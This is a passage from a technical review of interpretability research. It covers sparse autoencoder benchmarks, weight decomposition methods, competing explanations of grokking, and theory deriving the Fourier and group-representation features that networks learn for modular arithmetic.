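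The restricted versions were not entirely random, however. In one of them, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that is enough for a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature it was originally unrelated to. In another version, the directions were fixed, but the autoencoder could still learn when to use them. The experiment therefore shows that good scores are not enough to establish that a dictionary has found real features, but it doesn't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing.

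Another problem with automated ratings is that they can be high even for random structure, according to evidence cited by Joshi and colleagues. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), as its title indicates, applies the method to untrained networks. On chess and Othello, where the scores used an answer key, random networks did very badly. The problem may therefore lie more in the ratings than in the autoencoders.

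Artificial data can help to check the scores used to evaluate autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard set of tests for autoencoders on language models. One of its scores measures whether switching off a few features removes a false association, such as that between doctors and men. On artificial data, worse autoencoders scored higher on this test when many features were switched off at once. On a language model, this score and another fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. Chanin recommends dropping both. Probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable score, but it distinguished poorly between similar designs. On nine of the scores, training four similar autoencoders with three random seeds produced a different winner for each seed.

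### Which failures the tests had predicted

Some of these problems had appeared in known-answer tests before researchers met them on language models, but others had not.

| Problem on language models | Earlier evidence from known answers |
|---|---|
| Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features | Yes, on artificial data in 2022 |
| Simple probes detect concepts better | Yes, on chess and Othello in 2024 |
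| Dictionaries of different sizes disagree | No, they largely agreed on artificial data |
| Interpretability ratings are high for random structure | No, artificial features have no meaning to rate |

*SynthSAEBench* reproduces several more problems, such as the trade-off between features missing cases and raising false alarms. Its developers, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, take this as evidence that its results carry over to language models. But they already knew about these problems when they designed the benchmark, so it has been more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. Its most useful explanation concerns matching pursuit autoencoders, which select features one at a time. On language models, these autoencoders reconstruct activations very well but score badly on other tests. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features in the artificial data, reconstruction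 improved but the learned features got worse, so the autoencoders were evidently exploiting the overlap.

Researchers have repeatedly found a problem in a language model and then rebuilt it in a toy model. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used toy models to reproduce two problems from a language-model task. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a large constant to one dimension of artificial data to study features that never become active.

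Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that tests of this kind cover only what their designers thought to include. Their benchmark, for instance, treats every feature as a single direction. Language models store numbers and months on circles, which take at least two dimensions, so a high score would not show that an autoencoder handles such features well.

### Splitting the weights instead

An autoencoder describes what a network represents, but not how its weights compute it. Braun, Sharkey and others therefore began to split the weights into parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training stores mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

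Their first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, divided a network into components that were each as large as the network itself, which took a great deal of memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these components with much smaller pieces. They write each weight matrix as a sum

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

in which piece c reads the activations along one direction, V_c, and writes its result along another, U_c. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

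To find out which pieces an input needs, a small auxiliary network gives each piece a score g between 0 and 1. The procedure multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with g = 1 stays intact and a piece with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. Training then minimises three things:

- the difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights
- the difference between the outputs before and after the random shrinking
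- the scores g, so that the auxiliary network can't simply declare every piece necessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested the new method on the toy model of superposition. With five features in two dimensions, W has five columns, and an input with only the third feature active uses only the third column. The method should therefore split W into five pieces, one per column. It found those five and left its other 15 pieces close to zero. The pieces matched the columns' directions to three decimal places and their lengths to within 1%. The older method made the pieces about 10% too small and worked only within a narrow range of settings. It also failed when the researchers added a second matrix in the middle of the network, while the new method succeeded.

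Another test network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, so the functions had to share neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues were not sure how one of its two weight matrices should be decomposed. The older method had split it into about 100 components, one per function, while the new method treated it as a single block. They concluded that the earlier answer was wrong. They have good arguments for this, including a closer match to the original network, but it means the new method was judged partly against an answer it had helped to produce. The new method also split the block into roughly one piece per function when the penalty on g was too high. On a language model, there would have been no known answer to show that the penalty was wrong.

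### How far weight decomposition has come

Applying the method to a full language model required changes. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) observed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that nobody had checked whether stochastic decompositions survive the most damaging removals. Suppose one piece adds 1 to a score and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so both can look unnecessary, but removing only one changes the output. With thousands of pieces, random shrinking may rarely hit the worst combination. The new version therefore also searches for the most damaging combinations and trains the decomposition to withstand them. It also penalises pieces that many inputs need, because a single piece can otherwise combine unrelated computations.

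The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many of the pieces had a clear role. The researchers traced how pieces work together to close brackets and to choose gendered pronouns, and they changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing pieces by hand.

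The reconstruction was less complete. The original model's loss was 2.71. Using only the necessary pieces raised it to 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition still worked fairly well when a program spent 20 steps searching for damaging removals, but after 160 steps the output barely resembled the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches would be desirable, but nobody has established how much is enough. They also compared the method with transcoders, which replace an MLP with a sparse approximation. For the same number of active parts, their pieces gave better predictions when each method used its usual training objective, but were not clearly better when both used the same objective.

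The researchers' announcement, read out in May on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for large models that people care about. A reply in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* conceded that the method would have trouble separating circuits that are in the same layer and that the model uses at every position of every text. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) is more cautious than the announcement, and estimates that the method would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to handle frontier models, where researchers would have no known answers to check their progress against. The paper therefore looks only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs.

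*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has taken the idea furthest, applying it to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Its method learns features and pieces of the weights together, and trains on a signal at the weight matrix under study. The pieces were readable, and editing them changed the models' behaviour. In GPT-2, the method also refined the known circuit for naming the recipient in a sentence about two people, down to individual pieces of the weights.

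For both methods, success on toy models correctly suggested that researchers would find readable parts in language models, but it was a poor guide to whether those parts would be the right ones or more useful than simpler tools. The Conjecture result held on its own data, but much of it disappeared when the data had more features per dimension and most features were rare. The failures of autoencoders on chess and Othello were a better guide, because they also did worse than simple probes on language models. Weight decomposition has a shorter record. Researchers have applied it to models with billions of weights, but the evidence there is mainly readable pieces and successful edits. Autoencoders had produced similar evidence before researchers compared them with simple baselines.

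## Does the explanation of grokking hold beyond modular arithmetic?

Nanda and colleagues used their interpretation of the modulo 113 network to explain why its accuracy on unseen sums rose so late. This explanation is probably the best-known theoretical claim from work on a known algorithmic task. If it transfers, it should also explain late generalisation on other tasks and under other training settings.

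### The size of the delay

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described the effect, using tables of operations such as division modulo 97. A two-layer transformer trained on half of the division table got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 updates. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 updates, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect.

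The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table for rearrangements of five objects, cutting the data by 1% lengthened the median delay by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. On some operations, the network never generalised in the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised its examples, even with 95% of the table.

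Of the changes Power and colleagues tried, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped most. It more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most of the others. But they ran their original division example without it, so weight decay alone can't explain grokking in that case.

### Progress behind a flat curve

Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what changed inside their network during the wait. They borrowed the idea of a progress measure from research on another known task, sparse parity, in which a network has to say whether the number of 1s among a few chosen bits is odd. A progress measure changes smoothly before a sudden jump in performance and has a causal link to it. Nanda and colleagues built two from the five frequencies that the finished network uses:

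- **Restricted loss** is the loss when they keep only the waves at those five frequencies in the network's scores. It falls as the circle algorithm improves.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data when they delete those waves and keep everything else. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies and mostly survive the deletion, so this loss rises as the network comes to rely on the circle algorithm instead.

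Applied to saved versions of the network, the two measures divided training into three phases.

| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

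The general algorithm was therefore largely in place before test accuracy jumped. Until then, what the network had memorised still interfered with its answers to unseen sums. Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drove both later phases, since the weights shrank during circuit formation and shrank faster during cleanup. Their networks didn't grok without regularisation, a constraint that discourages overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also led to grokking, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

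He and colleagues found a less clear division between memorising and generalising in a two-layer network for addition modulo 23. The overfitted network already contained a rough version of the Fourier solution, in which each neuron mixed several frequencies. Weight decay then pruned all but the strongest. The weights kept growing during the first drop in test loss, whereas in the modulo 113 network they shrank. In the modulo 23 network, "cleanup" seems to have refined one imperfect solution rather than removed a separate memorising circuit.

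### Competition between circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea of competing solutions into a more general theory. In this theory, a memorising circuit and a general circuit can both fit the training data. The network learns the general circuit more slowly, but that circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally large scores with smaller weights. Once the network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by making its scores larger, but weight decay opposes the larger weights this requires. The network can reduce this conflict by shifting weight from the memorising circuit to the general one.

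Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data, because a memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra example, while a general circuit does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising needs one unit of weight per example and the general circuit needs 1,800 units in total. Memorising needs less weight with 1,000 examples, and the general circuit needs less with 3,000. The critical size is 1,800 examples, where both need the same weight.

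Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, but networks that relied almost entirely on the circle algorithm did not.

The theory also implies that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned to add perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same sums. When the subset was smaller than a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell from near-perfect to near zero, which they call ungrokking. As predicted, this threshold was the same whatever the strength of weight decay. They also observed ungrokking on many other algorithmic tasks.

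According to the theory, training near the critical dataset size could, but need not, produce a network that uses both the memorising and the generalising circuit. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with partial generalisation. In one, test accuracy settled at 83%.

Ungrokking is the best evidence for the theory, because Varma and colleagues predicted it before anyone had reported it and other explanations gave little reason to expect it. The main difficulty is grokking without weight decay, which they accept their theory doesn't fully explain. They suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits. They add that the sharp jump depends on having no circuits of intermediate speed and efficiency. Language modelling, however, needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably vary widely in both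 speed and efficiency.

### Features that change late

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) found a counterexample to theories of grokking based on weight decay. They trained a two-layer network on 90% of the sums modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew.

They attribute the delay to what theorists call lazy training. If w₀ stands for the starting weights, a lazy network's output for an input x is approximately

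f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where ∇f(w₀, x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output at the start. These sensitivities act as fixed features, and training only decides how to combine them. A network can fit its training data this way even if the features suit the task badly. Later it enters the "rich" regime, in which the features themselves change, and only then does it generalise.

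Large starting weights are one cause of laziness. For example, a network might output the product of its two weights. If both weights start at 10, each has to grow by only 0.5% to raise the output by 1, so the network hardly changes. If both start at 0.1, each has to grow about tenfold.

Kumar and colleagues think a network groks if it starts out lazy with poor features and has enough data to generalise eventually but not immediately. They studied a task in which the answer is the square of one hidden combination of D input numbers. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to generalise, but one that learns features needs only on the order of D (very roughly 10,000 and 100 examples when D = 100). If the number of examples is between these two, the network can generalise only after its features change.

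Their theory also lets them control how lazy a network is by multiplying its output by a constant. A larger constant makes the network lazier. By reducing the constant, they almost eliminated grokking in the transformer design that Nanda and colleagues had used, without changing the weight decay or the size of the initial weights. They can't predict exactly how much data a network needs or how long generalisation will be delayed.

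Later theoretical work supports the two-stage account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the rich one. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes grokking as a special case of poor initialisation.

### Weights that start too large

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had explained the delay by the size of the starting weights alone. They measured the best training loss a network could reach at each overall weight size, and the test loss that went with it. At large sizes the training loss was almost zero but the test loss was high. The test loss was lowest in a zone of intermediate sizes. A network that starts above this zone quickly fits its training data, and then has to wait for weight decay to shrink its weights. If it starts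 at size w₀, generalises at size w_c and has weight decay of strength γ, the wait is about

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the wait. In a network trained to imitate another network, the wait was indeed inversely proportional to weight decay for values from 0.03 to 1.

The counterexample with growing weights shows that grokking does not always require weights to shrink. Kumar and colleagues treat large starting weights as just one way of making a network lazy. Their results support this view, since they removed the delay in generalisation by adjusting the network's laziness without changing its starting weights. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

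### When the computer runs out of digits

None of this explains why many networks never generalise without regularisation. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey et al., 2025) traced this failure partly to rounding errors.

A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. If there are two possible answers and the right one leads by 2 points, its probability is 88%. Doubling both scores doubles the lead and raises the probability to 98%, so the loss falls although the answer is the same. Prieto and colleagues found that once a network has fitted its training data, its updates increasingly scale up the scores in this way, mostly by enlarging the existing weights, which delays more useful changes.

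Eventually the lead becomes large enough to cause rounding errors. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about one seventeen-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. If a wrong answer trails by 20 points, its exponential is about two billionths of the right answer's, so adding it doesn't change the total. When this happens with every wrong answer, the loss on that example becomes exactly zero, and so does the training signal from its correct answer. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In their experiments, generalisation stopped when the collapse began, and using 64-bit numbers postponed both.

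They tested the explanation with two changes to training. First, they replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

Networks trained on 40% of the sums modulo 113 then grokked without any regularisation, again while their weights grew substantially. Second, the researchers removed from every update the part that points along the current weights. This largely prevents the inflation, and it also removed the delay. One transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 perfectly within 400 updates.

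Weight decay pulls the weights back along that same direction, which would explain why it induces grokking so reliably. But the softmax can't be the only cause of the delay, because the modulo 23 network grokked with a squared-error loss and no softmax. Prieto and colleagues accept that lazy training explains part of the delay, and see numerical limits as a reason some networks never leave the lazy regime.

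Prieto and colleagues also showed that the delay doesn't come from modular addition itself. Networks in this field usually receive each number as a separate symbol. When the team instead gave every number a random 14-digit binary code, which made the sums harder to memorise, training and test accuracy rose together.

| Account | Why generalisation comes late | A prediction that held | A difficulty |
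|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | The general circuit is slower to learn | Training on too few examples reverses grokking | Grokking without weight decay |
| Starting weight size | The weights have to shrink first | The wait is inversely proportional to weight decay | Grokking while weights grow |
| Lazy to rich | The features change late | Scaling down the output removes the delay | No forecast of when the features will change |
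| Numerical limits | Updates inflate the scores | Removing the inflating part removes the delay | Grokking without a softmax |

These accounts are partly compatible, since weight decay could favour efficient circuits, push a network out of the lazy regime and limit inflation at the same time. But neither late feature learning nor rounding errors obviously explains why a network that has already learned good features should lose them when its training set shrinks. Circuit efficiency is still the best explanation for that result.

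### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, reproduced grokking with kernel machines, which predict an answer by comparing a new input with all the training examples. An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed measure of similarity and can't learn features, so they used a procedure that repeats three steps:

1. Fit a kernel machine exactly to the training data.
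2. Work out which directions in the input affect its output most.
3. Rescale the inputs to emphasise those directions.

On arithmetic modulo 61, the training loss was zero throughout, and the test loss barely changed over the first eight repetitions. Test accuracy then jumped to 100%. Neither loss predicted this jump, but the features had been improving steadily from the start.

The learned features form tables in which each row repeats the one above, shifted by one place, so each entry depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers (or sometimes their sum). Fourier waves are the natural building blocks of such tables. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable features of this kind, trained on every pair, carries out the same Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found in their transformer. Random tables with this structure were also enough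 for an ordinary kernel machine to generalise. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the data learned the task within several hundred passes through the data when their inputs were first transformed by such a table, but had not learned it after 3,000 passes without one.

This limits the circuit-based accounts. The procedure uses no gradient descent or weight decay, and it fits a new predictor each time, so no memorising circuit persists to be cleaned up. The algorithm and the gradual progress behind a flat curve still carried over. Kernel machines also suit the lazy-to-rich account well, because a machine with fixed features is the extreme case of a lazy learner, and the rescaling step changes the features. These results don't refute the competition account for transformers with weight decay, since the same kind of learning curve can have more than one cause.

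Grokking can also occur in other simple models. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method related to kernel machines. They also induced it on algorithmic data by adding irrelevant input dimensions.

### Images, reviews and molecules

Liu and colleagues used their theory to look for grokking on natural data. They predicted it would appear if they enlarged the starting weights and kept the training set small.

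A network trained on 1,000 of the usual 60,000 images of handwritten digits fitted them quickly, and its test accuracy improved much later. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the normal size, had overfitted within 100 updates and began to generalise after about 1,000, though without a sharp jump. When a network was trained to predict a property of molecules, with starting weights three times the normal size, its test loss fell sharply after about 10,000 updates. Neither the reviews nor the molecules showed grokking with standard starting weights.

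Liu and colleagues think grokking is stronger on algorithmic tasks because performance there depends more on how the network represents its inputs. A network with a poor representation of digits may still classify 95% of them correctly, but one with a poor representation of numbers can only guess at unseen sums.

These results support the theory, since it correctly predicted where grokking would appear. They are poor evidence that grokking is common, though, because Liu and colleagues had to choose unusual settings to produce it. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers have observed grokking on only a limited number of classification tasks.

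Language models pose a further problem because much of their training text is new to them. Nanda and colleagues tested the effect of fresh data on five-digit addition. When every batch contained new sums, training and test loss fell together in several sudden steps. The network grokked when they limited it to 700 examples. A network trained to continue repeated random sequences also grokked on limited data. With fresh data, its loss fell suddenly as induction heads formed, but there was no gap between training and test loss. A sudden improvement during a language model's training is therefore not necessarily grokking.

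To find grokking in pre-training, researchers would have to look for groups of examples that a model fits long before it can handle similar ones it hasn't seen. Prieto and colleagues cite two 2024 studies as signs that grokking is more widespread. One examined language models learning to copy. The other found that networks became more resistant to deliberately misleading inputs late in training. Calling this grokking stretches the term, because the original effect was a jump in ordinary test accuracy.

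In Li and Sreedhar's *Natural Ungrokking*, a small language model learned a pronoun rule and then lost it, which is closer to the reversal that Varma and colleagues found. But that model kept training on the same kind of text, and a more general habit, rather than memorisation, overrode the rule. The resemblance suggests, but doesn't establish, that efficiency under weight decay determines which rules a language model keeps.

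### Measures that need the answer first

Even if the explanation of grokking holds only for modular arithmetic, progress measures might still be useful as a method if they could warn engineers that a model is about to acquire an ability before its behaviour shows it. Restricted and excluded loss can't give this warning, because computing them requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by analysing the fully trained network. They also say that they could not predict when grokking would occur.

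Other researchers have used measures that need less.

| Measure | What researchers need to compute it |
|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | The frequencies in the finished network |
| Sparsity of frequencies in each neuron | The fact that the solution uses Fourier features |
| Regularity of the shifted tables | The general form of the solution |
| Similarity to the final features | The finished network, but not its algorithm |
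| Match between features and answers | The correct answers to test questions |
| Size of the weights | The current weights only |

He and colleagues tracked the sparsity of frequencies, which works for any modulus and doesn't require knowing which frequencies a network will use. Mallinar and colleagues used the third and fourth measures. Both measures improved steadily in kernel machines and neural networks while the test loss stayed flat. The fourth should apply to tasks that nobody has reverse-engineered, but researchers can compute it only after training ends.

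The last two measures can be used without knowing the network's mechanism or waiting for training to finish. Kumar and colleagues compared a network's features with the correct answers at the start of training to estimate how much the features would have to change, but this doesn't predict when they will change. The size of the weights is easy to monitor but hard to interpret, because it fell before the jump in the modulo 113 network and rose in several other networks that grokked.

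Nanda and colleagues suggested using many small, interpretable networks to look for measures that don't depend on the task, then applying those measures to large models. That plan could succeed even if every current account of grokking turned out to be specific to small networks. Nearly four years later, a November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still describes the typical progress measure as one that researchers derive from the finished mechanism and then apply to earlier checkpoints.

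## Can theory derive the learned algorithm from training?

If researchers could calculate in advance what a network will learn, they could build progress measures before training finishes. Theorists can now do much of this calculation for modular addition, at least for simplified networks.

*Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a clock. To find the time five hours after 9 a.m., someone can count up hour by hour, add 5 to 9 and subtract 12, remember the answer, or picture the hour hand turning. A network could also add in many ways, yet networks keep learning waves and circles. Researchers knew this from inspecting trained networks, but inspection did not explain why training produces this solution rather than another.

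### The network with the widest margin

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the waves from a preference for wide margins. For one pair of inputs, the margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. A network's margin is the smallest of these margins over the whole table. Doubling all the weights would increase it without changing any answer, so the paper compares networks whose weights have the same total size.

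The margin matters because we can work out what ideal training would produce by finding the network with the largest margin. This follows from an earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues (2019), which shows that the networks that minimise the loss plus a small penalty on the weights approach the largest possible margin as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

Morwani and colleagues worked this out for a network with one hidden layer and no attention. Each neuron has a number u(a) for every first input, v(b) for every second input and w(c) for every answer. It adds

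(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

to the score of answer c. The square takes the place of ReLU and supplies the product of u(a) and v(b), which the trigonometric formulas for addition need.

They proved that if such a network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the widest possible margin on all p² pairs, then three things must be true of it:

- In every neuron, u, v and w are cosine waves with the same frequency.
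- The offset of the output wave is the sum of the offsets of the two input waves.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 occurs in at least one neuron.

The proof gives all pairs equal weight, which the symmetry of the task allows. A neuron's average contribution to the margin is then proportional to

Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

where û(j) describes the strength and offset of the wave with frequency j in u, and likewise for v and w. Each term multiplies three strengths, but the limit on the total weight applies to their squares. Suppose u, v and w each have strength 1 at a single frequency, so that the neuron contributes 1. If it splits the same weight equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71. Each frequency then contributes 0.71³, or about 0.35, and the total is only 0.71. A neuron therefore does best with one frequency.

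Morwani and colleagues give an example of a network that adds every pair correctly with its weights spread over many frequencies, but it has a smaller margin. The networks they trained on addition modulo 71 approached the predicted margin, and their neurons had almost exactly one frequency each. In networks with ReLU and an ordinary weight penalty, a neuron typically had about 90% of its input power at one frequency.

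The theorem doesn't show that training will reach the widest margin. Its penalty adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, while ordinary weight decay uses squares. The theorem also requires all 56 frequencies for modulus 113, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. It does fit the exception that puzzled McCracken and colleagues, who found that networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every frequency. Morwani and colleagues analysed that kind of network, but their theorem doesn't explain why an embedding reduces the number of frequencies.

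"Feature emergence via margin maximization" proves a similar result for groups whose representations consist of real matrices. In a network with the widest possible margin, every neuron uses a single representation, and at least one neuron uses each representation except the trivial one. The proof needs a technical condition that holds for the groups of permutations of up to five objects. However, Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks trained on permutations of five objects differed in which representations they learned. Either those networks had not reached the widest margin, or the widest margin has different requirements for networks of their design.

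### One frequency at a time

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe how training gets to such a solution. Their theory concerns two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first, every neuron is dormant, meaning that its weights are too small to affect the output much. Training then repeats two steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the feature that would best reduce the remaining error. The first neuron to grow large enough becomes active.
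2. The active neurons adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, and so changes which feature is most useful to the neurons that are still dormant.

Kunin and colleagues define a neuron's utility as how well its output matches the remaining error, averaged over all inputs. Dormant neurons can reach the best direction before they grow much because their direction changes much faster than their size. In the network for modular addition, a neuron of size r changes direction at a rate proportional to r and size at a rate proportional to r², so when r is 0.01, its direction changes about a hundred times faster. The loss curve looks like a staircase, with flat stretches while neurons turn and sudden drops when they grow.

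In the main example, p is 20, and each number is encoded as the same pattern of 20 values, shifted by that number of places. The pattern is a sum of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The highest utility a neuron can reach by learning a wave is proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so it is 8 times as high for the strongest wave as for the next, and 64 times as high as for the weakest. A network with 18 neurons learned the waves from strongest to weakest. According to the theory, learning a wave of strength s lowers the loss by s²/p, so the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, and finally to zero. A simulation of the theory closely matched real training.

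The order in this example comes from the frequencies' unequal strengths. In the usual version of modular addition, each number has its own symbol, which makes all frequencies equally strong. The theory then does not predict that any frequency will come before another, so something else must determine the order.

According to He and colleagues, the random starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate each neuron, because frequencies compete within the neuron and one that starts stronger also grows faster. As a simplified illustration, suppose a frequency of strength s grows at the rate s². A frequency that starts at 0.02 reaches 1 at time 49, when one that started at 0.01 has only reached about 0.02.

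He and colleagues also explain how the surviving waves produce an answer. In their network, both numbers use the same input weights, and the output offset ends up at twice the input offset φ. Apart from its overall size, a neuron with a squared activation then adds this to the score of c:

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² · cos(wc + 2φ)

Most of this is noise. But if the neurons' offsets cover the circle evenly, the noise cancels, and the average is

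½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c))

He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. When the scores are summed over all frequencies, the right answer to a + b scores highest, with smaller peaks at 2a and 2b. For 9 + 5 modulo 23, 14 scores highest, and 18 (2a) and 10 (2b) each exceed the remaining answers by half as much as 14 does.

The same average also equals cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the pizza algorithm's score with its extra factor squared. Theorists have therefore come close to deriving the pizza algorithm from the training of a network that adds the two embeddings before its only nonlinear step.

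### From numbers to groups

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), by several of the same researchers, extends the analysis to every finite group. It proves that, with probability one over the random starting weights, each neuron settles on a single representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is a different representation). It also proves that, although a neuron could use all the entries of the representation's matrices independently, training makes its weight for a group element g depend on a single number. That number is found by applying g's matrix to a fixed vector and taking the result's component along a fixed direction.

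Wu, Jaburi and colleagues had found weights of this form in trained networks, in which the fixed vectors were the corners of a triangle or a similar shape. The theorem doesn't require the fixed vectors to be corners, so it derives part of their combined explanation but not the cosets.

The proof also assumes a simplified form of training, which first adjusts only the direction of each neuron's weights while their size stays fixed, then adjusts only their size while the direction stays fixed. It replaces the loss with an approximation that is accurate while the scores are small, and real training is proven to stay close to the approximate version only for a limited time. The researchers proved that the finished network gives the right answers only for groups in which the order of combining elements makes no difference, such as modular addition. For other groups they rely on experiments.

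In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied longer problems, in which a network has to combine k group elements in order. One example is working out the overall effect of k moves on a Rubik's Cube. They proved that a two-layer network with very small starting weights learns one representation at a time and tends to begin with those of low dimension. If each element has its own symbol, the utility of a representation of dimension n is proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2), provided its matrices are real. A four-dimensional representation therefore has half the utility of a one-dimensional one when k is 2, and a sixteenth when k is 5. They think this is why the order was hard to see in earlier experiments, which used two elements.

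*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations* seems to contradict this, because it reports that more neurons end up with high-dimensional representations. A representation of dimension d accounts for d² of a neuron's starting coordinates. For rearrangements of five objects, a six-dimensional representation accounts for 36 of the 120 coordinates and a one-dimensional representation for one, so the larger representation usually starts with a lead. The findings may be compatible, since Marchetti and colleagues predict which representation a network learns first, while the other result is about how many neurons learn each one. But the two analyses make different assumptions about the initial weights, and neither shows what a network with ordinary settings would do.

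Longer sequences also require far more neurons. For addition modulo an odd number p, the two-layer solution that Marchetti and colleagues constructed uses

(k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · (p − 1)/2

neurons. With p = 113, that is 336 for two numbers and 315,392 for ten. In more than 2,000 training runs, the width that networks needed to learn the task perfectly was consistent with this formula.

A deeper network can avoid this problem by combining elements in pairs, then combining the results, which takes about log₂ k layers. A recurrent network can combine them one at a time without needing more neurons for longer sequences. Marchetti and colleagues built both solutions by hand but did not prove that training finds either, although the recurrent networks they trained showed some of the expected structure. Applying the theory to language models would require such a proof, because these models have many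 layers.

### How many examples are enough

Most of these proofs assume the network trains on the whole table. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, also works out how much of the table a network needs.

Tian divides training into three stages. At first, the output layer fits the training examples while the hidden neurons are still nearly random. The error signal that reaches the hidden neurons then begins to carry information about the right answers, and each neuron learns separately by climbing an energy function

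E(w) = ½ |Yᵀσ(Xw)|²

where X lists the inputs, Y the correct answers (after subtracting their average), σ is the activation function and w the neuron's weights. E is large when the neuron's activation is informative about the answer. In the last stage the neurons interact. Neurons with similar features push each other apart, and the error signal changes so that only the missing features are still worth learning.

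For group tasks with a squared activation, Tian proved that every peak of E corresponds to a single representation. In modular addition with an odd modulus, each peak corresponds to a single frequency and all the peaks are equally high. This agrees with the finding that different training runs end with different frequencies.

The peaks for modular addition remain if the training set contains on the order of M log M random pairs, where M is the modulus. The required share of all possible pairs is therefore proportional to (log M)/M, which falls by a factor of about six between M = 113 and M = 1,009. In Tian's experiments, the boundary between memorising and generalising closely followed this curve for modular addition and for several groups made by combining smaller moduli. With too few examples, the peaks change and may correspond to memorised pairs. Tian proved this for an extreme case in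 which every training pair has the same answer.

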